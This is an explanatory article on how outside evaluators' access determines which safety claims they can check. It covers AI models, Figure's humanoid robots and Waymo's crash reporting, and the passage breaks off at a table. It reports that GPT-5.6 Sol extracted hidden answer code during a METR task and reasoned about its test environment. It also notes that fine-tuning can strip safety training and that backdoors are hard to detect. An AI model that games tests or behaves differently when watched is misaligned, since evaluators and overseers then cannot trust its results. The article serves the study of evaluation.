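# How evaluators' access to AI models, robots and drug trials determines which safety claims they can verify

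## Kinds of access and kinds of claim

In an external evaluation, a person or organisation outside the company that made a product tests it or checks the company's claims about it. Evaluators of most consumer goods, such as child car seats, need nobody's permission. In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that a seat meets the federal standard, which involves a simulated frontal crash. Consumer Reports, a non-profit, used to crash seats at 30 mph on the federal criteria and now has an outside laboratory do it at 35 mph. The test bench has cushions and hardware from a real vehicle, and a surface in front of it represents the back of the front seat, where children most often hit their heads. Consumer Reports staff buy every sample in ordinary stores, so manufacturers don't have to agree to the test. In February 2025, ClickOrlando's *These child car seats did not do well in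 Consumer Reports' crash tests* (2025) reported concerning results for two seats, one from Diono and one from Peg Perego. FOX6's *Child car seat crash test results* pointed out that both met the federal standard.

Nobody can do the same with a humanoid robot that its maker has shown only on film, or with an AI model that exists only on its developer's servers, because neither is for sale. An evaluator has to ask the developer, who decides what to hand over, for how long and on what terms. Those decisions largely determine which of the developer's claims the evaluator can check.

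### What an evaluator can be given

The usual terms for kinds of access come from software testing and computer security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adapted them to AI. A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. When someone sends the model text, it uses the weights to compute a long series of intermediate values, called activations, and then an answer.

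With black-box access, the evaluator can only give the system inputs and see its outputs, as any chatbot user can. Grey-box access adds some of the internals or some controls, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or a limited ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the evaluator chooses). White-box access is full access to the weights and activations, including the freedom to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues also describe an arrangement just short of white-box access, in which evaluators can run any procedure they like on the model through a controlled interface that prevents them from copying the weights.

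Outside-the-box information covers documents, data, logs, code and staff testimony about how a system was built, tested and used. It is separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access. Documents alone don't let an evaluator run tests on the model, but even an evaluator who has the weights needs documents to find out what the developer did when its own tests went badly.

Deeper access mostly helps evaluators search for failures. With the weights, an evaluator can calculate how each small change to an input would shift the output and use this to steer towards a failure, where a black-box tester has to guess. Casper and colleagues recount that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, two closed models from 2023, on open models whose weights they had. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a language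 model's safety training, and so reveal whether a model that refuses to help with a crime is still able to.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about the model, and time. Information lets evaluators interpret what they see. For example, if they can read the developer's standing instructions to the model, they can tell whether it failed to answer a dangerous question because it did not know the answer or because the instructions forbade it. Time determines whether they can build their own tests. With three weeks or less, evaluators mostly run existing tests and find the obvious problems, and they seldom get to repeat a test that broke. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. A shortage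 of any of the three can lead an evaluator to miss a dangerous ability or overstate one.

Each of the three can compensate a little for a lack of the others. An evaluator who can see the probability of a forbidden answer saves days, because they do not have to estimate it by asking the question thousands of times. But Charnock and colleagues do not think that one can replace another. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, is very hard to find from the outside even with the complete training data, and extensive documentation is of little use to a team with four days to read it.

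Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserve "white-box" for access that also lets evaluators rewrite the training objective. Even their black-box category includes versions of the model without refusal training, a switch for the safety filters, and the raw chain of thought (the unedited text in which a model reasons before it answers). Two teams that both report "black-box access" may therefore have had very different access, so a plain list of what the developer supplied is more informative than the label.

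### Who chooses the sample and who can stop the report

Consumer Reports buys the car seats it tests, so a manufacturer cannot send it an unusually good one. AI developers, however, usually choose what evaluators see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for professional audits of the leading AI companies, explains that a developer keeps many versions of a model at once, including research models, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An accurate audit of the flagship model can therefore miss a riskier system that nobody mentioned. The paper suggests remedies including random sampling of logs and a rule from financial auditing that the auditor should draw an unfavorable conclusion when a company withholds something without good reason.

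The other condition is whether the developer can prevent publication. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. METR reported that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four AI companies. None of them could veto the report, though each could withhold its own non-public information from the public or leave the pilot without outsiders knowing.

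A veto over publication matters even if the developer never uses it. If developers can block unfavourable evaluations, someone who reads five favourable ones cannot tell whether there were five evaluations or fifteen, so the five are weak evidence about models in general. The right to withdraw without disclosing it has much the same effect.

Some AI evaluations come close to the car-seat case. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as partnerships, but labels a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement". Both developers publish weights that anyone can download.

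### Five kinds of claim

The amount of access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Five kinds of claim come up often, and all of them have everyday examples.

An existence claim is a claim that a system can do something, or has done it, at least once. If a neighbour says that her dog can open the fridge, a visitor can verify the claim by watching the dog do it once in her kitchen.

A rate claim is about how often something happens, such as a bus company's claim that one in twenty of its buses arrives late. One punctual bus is almost no evidence for or against that claim. To check it, a passenger needs a count over many journeys and the number of minutes the company allows before it calls a bus late.

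An absence claim is a claim that something is not present, such as a seller's statement that a house has no dry rot. In AI, it is typically a claim that a model has no flaws, hidden aims or dangerous abilities.

An identity claim is a claim that the thing tested matches the thing sold, deployed or described. For example, a delivered sofa is supposed to be the same model as the one in the showroom.

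A conduct claim is a claim about what somebody did. Suppose a landlord tells a tenant that an electrician inspected the wiring in March. Even if the tenant tests every socket in the flat and finds them all sound, she won't know whether the inspection took place. She would need to see the invoice or ask the electrician.

Developers' statements tend to combine these kinds of claim. "Independent experts tested this model and found no serious risk" contains a conduct claim (experts tested it), an identity claim (they tested this model and not an earlier version) and something that most readers will take for an absence claim. Brundage and colleagues try to separate such claims by giving sample conclusions for each of four levels of audit. At the lowest level, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This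 is an honest account of a search, but it is much weaker than a claim that the system lacks the ability. One level up, the auditor might confirm that the company followed its own release procedure, a conduct claim that must be checked through records and interviews. Auditors at that level would also check identity by comparing statistical signatures of the audited model with those of the deployed one.

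### Why one success is enough and a thousand clean tests are not

One instance is enough to establish an existence claim. An absence claim covers every case, including those nobody has tried, so a single counterexample refutes it, and clean test results can establish it only if the tests cover every possibility. Such exhaustive testing is sometimes possible, as when a house buyer with enough money and persistence lifts every floorboard.

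Evaluators cannot test every possible input to a language model. Such models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different inputs of only ten tokens, and real inputs can run to thousands. A billion tests would leave practically all of the ten-token inputs untried. If only one odd phrase triggers a failure, tests that omit it will miss the failure, however evenly they cover the other inputs. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that black-box audit methods "can only show the existence of failures", and that no finite number of queries supports a guarantee without extra assumptions.

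An absence claim about an ability is harder still to verify, because a model may fail at a task even though it has the skill. The evaluator may have asked badly or left out a tool that the model needed. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and weak elicitation makes a poor result less convincing as evidence that the ability is absent.

White-box access gives evaluators another way to gather evidence that a model lacks a particular behavior. Casper and colleagues use the example of sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to flatter its user's opinions. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An evaluator with access to the activations can train a small classifier to detect from them whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not carry that information forward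 and so cannot tailor its answers to it. This is stronger evidence than any number of conversations without flattery, but it is not proof, because a better classifier might have succeeded. Casper and colleagues also call the methods imperfect.

Existence claims also have a weakness. A success supports one only if the observer knows what produced it. A person may be steering the robot remotely, or an AI model may have found the answer key. In one of its tasks, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. That run showed that the model could extract the code, but not that it had the ability the task was meant to measure.

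### The rule of three

A clean record cannot show that the failure rate is zero, but it can put a ceiling on it. The standard tool is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), a group of surgeons in Cologne, recommended to their profession in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They had in mind the surgeon who has never yet had a certain complication and concludes that the operation is safe. The rule itself goes back to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, with the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

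Suppose that a system fails in any one trial with probability p, and that trials are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean run of n trials would be a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

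n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than one in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Eypasch and colleagues advise using this approximation for n above 30.

With 300 trials and no failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, and the exact equation gives 0.99%. As a check, a system with a true failure rate of 1% would complete 300 trials without a failure with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

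A service that handles ten million requests a day could fail on one per cent of them, or 100,000 a day, and still be consistent with the test result. To lower the bound to one in a million, an evaluator needs three million trials without a failure.

The bound holds only if the trials fairly represent real use, and trials of AI systems can fail to do so in several ways. First, the trials may not be independent, since 300 rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to 300.

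The trials also have to be representative of the conditions that the system will meet. Consumer Reports added the extra surface to its test bench because a sled with nothing in front of the child leaves out the object that does much of the harm. Black-box evaluators choose their own inputs, so their results depend on what they thought to ask. If the developer knows the questions beforehand, it can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying fault. Records of how people use the system, which are outside-the-box information, would help evaluators choose better inputs.

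A measured failure rate also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. If a tester sees one failure in 300 trials and discards it as a glitch, the reported upper bound on the failure rate is 1% when it should be about 1.6%. Evaluators can also disagree in good faith about what to count. METR tried to estimate the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, at which GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

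The system must also stay the same after the test, as a car seat more or less does. An AI product's behaviour depends on the model and on everything around it, including the standing instructions, the filters, the tools it may use and the software that routes each request to a model. Brundage and colleagues call changes in that surrounding layer "configuration drift", and they warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. The version that evaluators have before release may also differ from the one that ships.

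Among the products discussed so far, the last condition is peculiar to AI. A car seat performs the same on a sled whether or not anyone is grading it, but some AI models behave differently when the situation looks like a test. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, more trials of the same type do not help, because they only tighten the bound on how it behaves in tests. An evaluator has some chance of noticing the difference with access to raw chains of thought and activations, but very little with outputs alone.

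### Checked by an evaluator, checked by the public

An evaluator who has had a model's weights for a month may have very good grounds for a claim, but readers of the evaluator's report have only the report. This difference hardly matters for car seats, because Consumer Reports describes its method and a doubter can buy the same seat and pay another laboratory to crash-test it. Few people will, but a sloppy or dishonest tester risks being found out by someone who does.

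With an unreleased model, the public has to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. This is usually an improvement, and Brundage and colleagues think it is unavoidable, since many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. They base the arrangement on financial auditing, in which auditors examine a company's books so that investors do not have to. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in scandal after auditors had approved their accounts, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients for their income.

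Readers sometimes have to take a specific claim on trust. METR says in its report on the four companies that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was redacted. METR calls this a subjective judgment, and nobody outside the exercise can test it without seeing the redacted material.

The public can also check some of the claims that evaluators verify. If a model has written a working program or a mathematical proof, anyone can run the program or check the proof without access to the model, although that does not show that the model produced it unaided. Once a developer puts a model on sale, outsiders can repeat the black-box tests, as long as the company still offers the version that the evaluators had. The public can seldom check conduct claims. For example, the evidence of whether a company followed its own release procedure is in meeting minutes, messages and employees'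 memories, which stay inside the company unless it chooses to share them or someone with legal power forces it to.

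## Figure's humanoid robots: claims backed by video and company figures

Figure AI (Figure) is a Californian company that builds humanoid robots for factories, warehouses and eventually homes. Brett Adcock founded it in 2022, and by September 2025 investors valued it at $39 billion. Its current robot, Figure 03, replaced Figure 02, which had worked in a BMW plant. Laboratories cannot buy either robot off the shelf. *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock by Modern Robotics & A.I., notes that Figure has published few deployment numbers and that nobody independent has tested its home demonstrations. Outsiders have to judge the robots from videos, the company's own totals, a customer's remarks and a former employee's lawsuit.

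### Two hundred hours of packages

On 13 May 2026 Figure began a livestream of its robots sorting packages. Each robot had to find a package's barcode, pick up the package and send it along a conveyor belt with the barcode facing down. According to TechRadar's *Figure AI streamed humanoid robots sorting packages for 8 hours straight*, three Figure 03 robots took turns, and Adcock put their pace at about three seconds per package, which he called human speed. Figure had planned to run them for eight hours, in answer to a challenge from Scott Walter, an industrial automation veteran. It ended the run after about 200 hours and, by its own count, 249,560 packages.

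Viewers could confirm a fair amount of this. They could see that the robots picked up packages, how long they kept going, and whether they dropped any. They could also check whether the company's counts were consistent. Adcock reported more than 30,000 packages after the first day, and OODA Loop's *Figure AI’s humanoid robots sort 88,000 packages in 72 hours* gives a later figure. Both figures and the final total work out to between 1,220 and 1,250 packages an hour, or about one every 2.9 seconds. Anyone with a recording could count the packages in a ten-minute stretch and check whether there were about 200.

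A live broadcast is also better evidence than an edited clip, which may show the best of fifty attempts. Figure had announced in advance that the run would last eight hours, so its audience would have noticed if it had thrown away a bad one. The stream did not show how many rehearsals had failed beforehand. That number doesn't affect the claim that the robots can do this job for a long stretch, but it matters a great deal for any claim about how reliably they do it.

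### Who controlled the robots

Even the existence claim holds only if the robots acted on their own. Adcock said that the run involved no teleoperation (remote control by a human). Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoid robots sort packages without intervention* repeats his statement from Bloomberg. Some viewers did not believe him, and Tesla's demonstrations of its own humanoid, Optimus, had given them reasons to be suspicious.

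In January 2024 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, posted a video of an Optimus robot folding a shirt. Viewers spotted a human hand at the edge of the picture making matching movements, and Musk added that the robot could not yet do this autonomously. That October, Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event near Los Angeles. Bloomberg reported that people had remotely controlled some of what the robots did. In December 2025, a video from a Tesla event in Miami showed an Optimus knocking over water bottles, raising both hands to its head and falling backwards. Many people thought the robot was copying an operator taking off a virtual-reality headset, which teleoperators often wear.

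During Figure's livestream, one of the robots appeared to touch its head too, and some viewers drew the same conclusion. The gesture is weak evidence, because Figure trained its first Helix model, the software that controls its robots, on about 500 hours of teleoperated movement, and a robot that learns by imitating operators may pick up their mannerisms. TechRadar's reviewer also doubted the headset theory, partly because they thought Figure had no reason to lie. But investors are paying for autonomy, which gives Figure an obvious motive to exaggerate it, although a motive does not show that it did.

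Teleoperation is a normal way to develop a robot, and companies often use it openly. IBTimes UK's *An $89K AI Robot Is Learning to Interact With Humans in NYC* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the electric-car company Faraday Future let visitors to a Brooklyn park interact with an $89,000 humanoid that a person controlled remotely while its developers collected data. Remote control can also be partial. For example, a remote helper might take over for a few seconds an hour, whenever a robot gets stuck, and the video would look almost exactly like one of an autonomous robot.

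According to OODA Loop, the robots' software makes all its decisions on board, so they should not need an outside connection. A visiting engineer could easily check this by cutting the robots' radio links for an hour, or putting the whole station in a room with metal screening, and watching whether the sorting continued. Either test requires access to Figure's premises and permission to interfere with the robots, but viewers could only watch the video.

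### What "no failures" means for a sorting robot

Figure's record was clean, but descriptions of it differ. After the first day, Adcock claimed "zero failures", according to a Business Insider quote in Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. The text of Human Progress' *Humanoid robots process 250k packages without failure* claims only that the robots finished 200 hours without a hardware failure. During the run, OODA Loop reported that Figure would keep streaming until a robot physically broke down. If that was the plan, Figure changed it, because it stopped with all the robots apparently in working order.

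These definitions can give different results for the same run. A package that goes down the belt with its barcode facing up is a sorting error but not a hardware failure. TechRadar's reviewer watched part of the first eight hours and saw a couple of packages go wrong. At three seconds per package, the robots would handle 9,600 packages in eight hours. If they made only two errors in that time and continued at the same rate, they would make about fifty over the full run, which would be a good performance but not an error-free one. Viewers also had no sure way to tell whether one robot replaced another because of a routine battery change or a fault.

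Suppose the narrow claim is true and no robot stopped work because of a fault in 200 hours. By the rule of three, the rate of such stoppages could still be as high as 3/200, or 1.5% per hour. That is about one stoppage every 67 hours, or roughly one every seven ten-hour shifts. A robot that broke down every 250 hours on average would still have about a 45% chance of running for 200 hours without a breakdown.

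Even the 1.5% holds only if a robot is about as likely to fail in one hour as in any other. But machines wear out, and because the robots worked in shifts, none of them worked for the full 200 hours. If a part tends to fail after 500 hours of use, the livestream was too short to reveal it.

Figure also chose the setting for the livestream, in which the robots did one task at one station in its San Jose headquarters. In September 2026 the company released results from tests of its Helix 2.5 software on household tasks in 30 San Francisco Bay Area homes where the robots had not trained. They completed 237 of 420 trials, or about 56%. The two results don't contradict each other, because the tasks and the software both differ, but they do show that 200 good hours at a conveyor belt are little evidence of how well the robots would work in a kitchen.

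The home trials are the better evidence in one respect, because Figure published its failures along with its successes. If the 420 trials were independent, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. It is probably wider, because each home had 14 trials on average and one cramped kitchen can cause several failures. A larger problem is that Figure ran the trials itself and decided what counted as completing a task.

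Two months later the company went back to short clips. On 18 November 2026 Musk said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged, and gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple after someone moved the table. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second video in which a Figure 03 picks up an apple, a person moves the table, and the robot finds the apple again. He described it as fully autonomous and "zero shot", meaning that the robot had no training for that task. Viewers cannot tell from the clip how many times Figure tried, and they have only Adcock's word that the robot was autonomous and had no special training.

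### BMW as a witness

BMW has seen far more of Figure's robots than anyone who has only watched the company's videos. The two companies announced a commercial agreement in January 2024 but did not publish its price or duration. After a first trial of several weeks at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, BMW Group said that there were no Figure robots at the plant and that it had no timetable for bringing any in.

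In February 2025 Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But BMW spokesman Steve Wilson told Del Rey (2025), for the Fortune article *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI*, that a single Figure robot worked in the plant at any given time, and that it practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours. Some time in March the work moved into live production, still with one robot doing one job. It moved sheet-metal parts from a container to a fixture, where other machines welded them together.

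At the end of March Adcock posted a video from the plant in which a second Figure robot stood idle next to the working one. Del Rey asked whether it was part of the fleet or a prop, and BMW would not say. *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* (周, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on a Forbes profile of Adcock, later reported that in the 2025 project one robot worked while another was on site to take over when the first needed charging. This is a sensible arrangement, but most people would not expect "fleet" to mean two robots taking turns.

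In June 2026, Figure released another video from the plant, showing four robots. According to 周, BMW said that only one of them completed any work, and Figure had sent five to ten employees to help with the filming.

In both cases real footage gave a false impression, and the public learned this because the customer had been on site. BMW's statements deserve some extra weight because it was awkward for BMW too to admit that its celebrated robot project involved one machine practising after hours. But BMW declined to comment on the difference between its account and Adcock's, and referred the question to him.

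### Totals without an error rate

*F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which Figure published when it retired the Figure 02, describes an 11-month deployment at the plant with more than 1,250 hours of running time, more than 90,000 parts loaded and a contribution to more than 30,000 X3 cars. It also lists three measures of success. The robot had 84 seconds to complete a cycle of loading three parts, including 37 seconds for the loading itself. It had to place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift. The target for interventions, when a person has to pause or reset the robot, was zero per shift.

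Figure gives its targets for accuracy and interventions but not its results. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles. At an accuracy of exactly 99%, 300 of those cycles would have failed, but the published totals would be the same at 95% or 99.9%. Figure does seem to have the records, since it writes that "every intervention logged" helped it to design the next robot. It also says that there were few hardware failures, without giving a number, and that the forearm failed most often.

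The totals allow a few checks. At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or 25 working weeks. That agrees with Figure's mention of six months of daily running, so the rest of the 11 months presumably went on testing and setup. The pace is harder to interpret. Thirty thousand cycles in 1,250 hours is one every 150 seconds, whereas a robot that kept to the 84-second cycle would have loaded about 160,000 parts in that time. Perhaps the production line didn't need parts any faster, or stopped for reasons unrelated to the robot. The robot may also have been slow or often needed help. Either Figure's intervention log or BMW's production records would distinguish between these explanations.

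BMW has since praised the project twice. In February 2026 BMW Group announced that the robot had helped produce more than 30,000 cars within ten months, and gave the same totals for parts and hours as Figure. It also said the pilot had confirmed that humanoid robots can do precise, repetitive work safely. On 25 June, BMW Group (2026) announced a new job for Figure 03, taking unsorted components out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. It repeated that the robots had worked safely.

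Some of what BMW's release says may be independent confirmation. BMW knows how many cars it built and would have noticed if a robot had kept failing to load the welding fixture. But the release also includes an estimate of 1.2 million steps that almost certainly came from Figure. If BMW took the other totals from Figure too, they don't independently confirm Figure's count. The June release also gives two lengths for the project, ten months in BMW's own text and 11 in a quotation from Adcock. BMW describes the robot as working ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday within those ten months. If it had done so throughout, it would have run for more than 2,000 hours instead of 1,250.

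There is even less evidence for the word "safely". Neither release includes a count of incidents or interventions, or any information on how close people came to the robot while it moved. Even if it injured nobody in 1,250 hours, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its injury rate at one per 417 hours, a rate no factory would tolerate. The true rate could be far lower, but a pilot of this size can't establish that.

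BMW can examine a robot thoroughly. Its procedure for new suppliers starts with an assessment on paper, followed by laboratory tests at the manufacturer's site using real tasks from BMW plants. If those go well, BMW carries out a trial deployment and then a pilot. But it does this to decide whether to use the robot, and it doesn't have to report the results publicly. It also wants to look like a technology leader, as its board members and managers say in the press releases, and it is still working with Figure, so its praise is weaker evidence than its corrections. The decision to continue with Figure 03 is some evidence in the robot's favor, since BMW has seen the error rates and was apparently not put off. How strong that evidence is depends on what BMW pays, which neither company has disclosed.

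### The Gruendel lawsuit

The most serious claims about Figure's robots come from Robert Gruendel, who was the company's head of product safety until it dismissed him in September 2025. That November he sued for wrongful dismissal in a federal court in California, alleging that Figure had fired him for raising safety concerns.

He alleges in his complaint that he ran impact tests on the Figure 02 in July 2025 and that the robot, moving very fast, struck with twenty times the force at which people start to feel pain. He estimated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door.

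Other allegations concern Figure's managers. 周 recounts that, according to the lawsuit, Adcock asked Gruendel in early 2025 what it would take to put robots in homes. Gruendel drew up a plan focused on detecting nearby objects so that the robot would not hit people or other living things, and Adcock stopped answering his messages about it. When Gruendel pushed for measures to reduce the risk, another executive allegedly warned him, figuratively, that Adcock would have them all shot.

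A Figure spokesperson said that the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that none of his claims had been tested at trial as of December 2026. For now, the impact measurements are Gruendel's own account of tests he ran at Figure, and the company disputes his story.

A verdict might not establish how hard the robot hits, because the lawsuit is about why Figure fired Gruendel. California whistleblower law generally protects employees who had reasonable cause to believe what they reported, even if it turns out to be wrong, so he could win without proving how much force the robot exerts. He could also lose despite accurate measurements if the court accepts Figure's reason for firing him, or the two sides could settle and say nothing more. The lawsuit may be most useful to outsiders if it makes evidence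 public, because a court can order a company to hand over test reports and internal messages that no journalist could obtain.

An outside laboratory could test Gruendel's claim about force by having the robot swing its arm as fast as it can at an instrumented dummy head, recording the peak force, and comparing it with the forces known to fracture skulls. Engineers already measure how hard industrial robots would hit a person, using a sensor behind a spring and a pad that imitate the stiffness of a particular part of the body. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification from the International Organization for Standardization, sets limits for robots that share a workspace with people. The limit for steady pressure on the forehead is 130 newtons, about the weight of a 13-kilogram object, and the specification does not permit any moving blow to the head.

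A single properly recorded blow above the fracture level would confirm the claim. A reassuring result would also be stronger evidence of safety than a language model passing a safety test, because engineers can calculate the robot's worst case and try to produce it. The force of a blow depends on the arm's speed and mass, the power of the motors and the padding. The engineers would need permission to command movements directly and to switch off any speed limit in the software, because people fear an accident in which the software fails. If they could only ask the robot to do ordinary tasks such as folding towels, they would learn very little about its strongest blow.

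Gruendel's allegations concern the Figure 02, which the company has retired. Figure 03 has soft components that, according to Adcock, Figure designed for enhanced safety. A favorable result from a Figure 03 would be good news for future customers but would neither confirm nor refute Gruendel's measurements. To check his measurements, the laboratory would also need a surviving Figure 02 with the July 2025 software, or at least the raw data from his tests.

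A force test of a two-legged robot's arms would not cover other dangers in a home, such as the robot falling on someone. Laboratory tests also can't show how often the robot will strike a person in ordinary use. Measuring that would require collecting incident reports from many homes over a long time, as American regulators do for driverless car crashes.

### Tests on robots that other people run

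Evaluators can test a robot's software themselves instead of relying on the developer's demonstrations. For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) set up a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions who all use the same type of robot, a single arm with a gripper and cameras. Developers submit a policy, the program that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, and the evaluators test it on their own robots.

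Each evaluator chooses a task and a scene, such as putting a marker in a cup on a cluttered desk. The system assigns two policies without revealing which they are, and the evaluator runs both on the same task from the same starting position. The evaluator then scores how far each one got and records which did better. A statistical model similar to those used to rank chess players combines the comparisons into a single ranking. The first round had more than 600 comparisons among seven policies, an average of about 29 for each of the 21 possible pairs.

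Figure's videos raise several doubts that this design removes. The developer doesn't choose the task, the room or the take, and can't leave out failures. It also can't rehearse the tasks, because it doesn't know them in advance. Evaluators don't know whose policy they are running, so they can't favour a famous laboratory even by accident. Remote control would also be difficult, but it remains possible if the policy runs on the developer's own server and the evaluator's robot connects to it over the internet. A person or a different program could then be controlling the robot. To exclude that, evaluators would have to run the software on their own computers.

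RoboArena's rankings are relative, so the top-ranked policy may still fail at half of what people ask of it. The comparisons are also much shorter than a ten-hour shift, and they don't measure the force of a collision or the risk to a person standing nearby. More importantly, they test software on a standard arm bolted in place, while Figure sells its software and robot as one product. Software written for a walking robot with two hands would need substantial changes to run on that arm, and the test still wouldn't measure the performance of Figure's forearms or its balance. Independent evaluators would need several Figure 03 robots in their own laboratories to run the same kind of blind comparison, and they could get them only from Figure or one of its customers.

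## Waymo and Cruise: driverless cars judged by crash reports

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Outsiders can ride in its robotaxis, but they can't buy one, take it apart or run its software on a test track. However, unlike Figure's robots, the cars work on public streets, so when one hits something, the other driver, the police, a hospital or an insurer often has a record of it. Over enough miles, those records make it possible to check Waymo's main safety claim, that its cars injure people at a far lower rate than human drivers do.

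### The federal crash-reporting order

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required crash reports on automated vehicles since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and run until April 2028. They apply to the companies on an attached list, including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators. They cover both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake under a human's supervision.

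A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the end of the crash. This prevents companies from leaving out crashes in which the software handed over control at the last moment. A crash also counts if the company's car allegedly contributed to it without touching anything, for example by braking suddenly. The reporting deadline starts once the company has notice of the crash, even if that notice is only a news story, an insurance claim or a lawsuit and the company hasn't confirmed the facts.

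The reporting deadline is five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For driverless cars, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs a tow. Operators of driverless cars must also report less serious crashes by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report a crash only if their car hit something or no other vehicle was involved.

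Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to update the report on the tenth day. There was also no minimum amount of property damage for a crash to be reportable. NHTSA changed the rules to reduce the burden on companies. The change has little effect on counts of injury crashes, but it makes counts of minor crashes from before and after June 2025 hard to compare.

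NHTSA publishes the reports. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. They must mark the exact words they want to withhold from the narrative and justify the request, but NHTSA still sees the full text. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost a company up to $27,874 per day in penalties, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

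However, the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so the crash reports alone can't give a crash rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) had to estimate the total mileage of all American driverless cars from milestones that Waymo had announced. It estimated that Waymo's cars had driven about 170 million miles by December 2025, then divided that by Waymo's share of the industry, which was 49% by one measure and 68% by another. This gives an estimated industry total of nearly 350 million miles by the first measure and 250 million by the second.

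### Waymo against human drivers

The latest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo took the company's crashes from the federal reports, regardless of who was at fault, and compared them with benchmarks for human drivers on similar roads and in similar places. According to Waymo, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

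eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* adds that the study found 85% fewer serious injuries. That result rests on very few crashes. At the human rate that Waymo now uses, an average driver would have had about 12 such crashes over the same distance, so an 85% reduction means that Waymo had about two.

Waymo's website has newer figures, calculated with similar methods. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. It reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, and 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, including about 3 with a serious injury or a death.

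A 2024 study by Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared claims for damages involving Waymo's cars and human drivers. Human Progress quotes its finding that in 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, when human drivers would have had 78 and 26. Swiss Re drew the human baseline from more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles and adjusted it for the zip codes where Waymo operated. The newness of Waymo's cars explains little of the gap, since compared with recent human-driven models with features such as automatic braking, Waymo (2024) still reported 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

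| Measure | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
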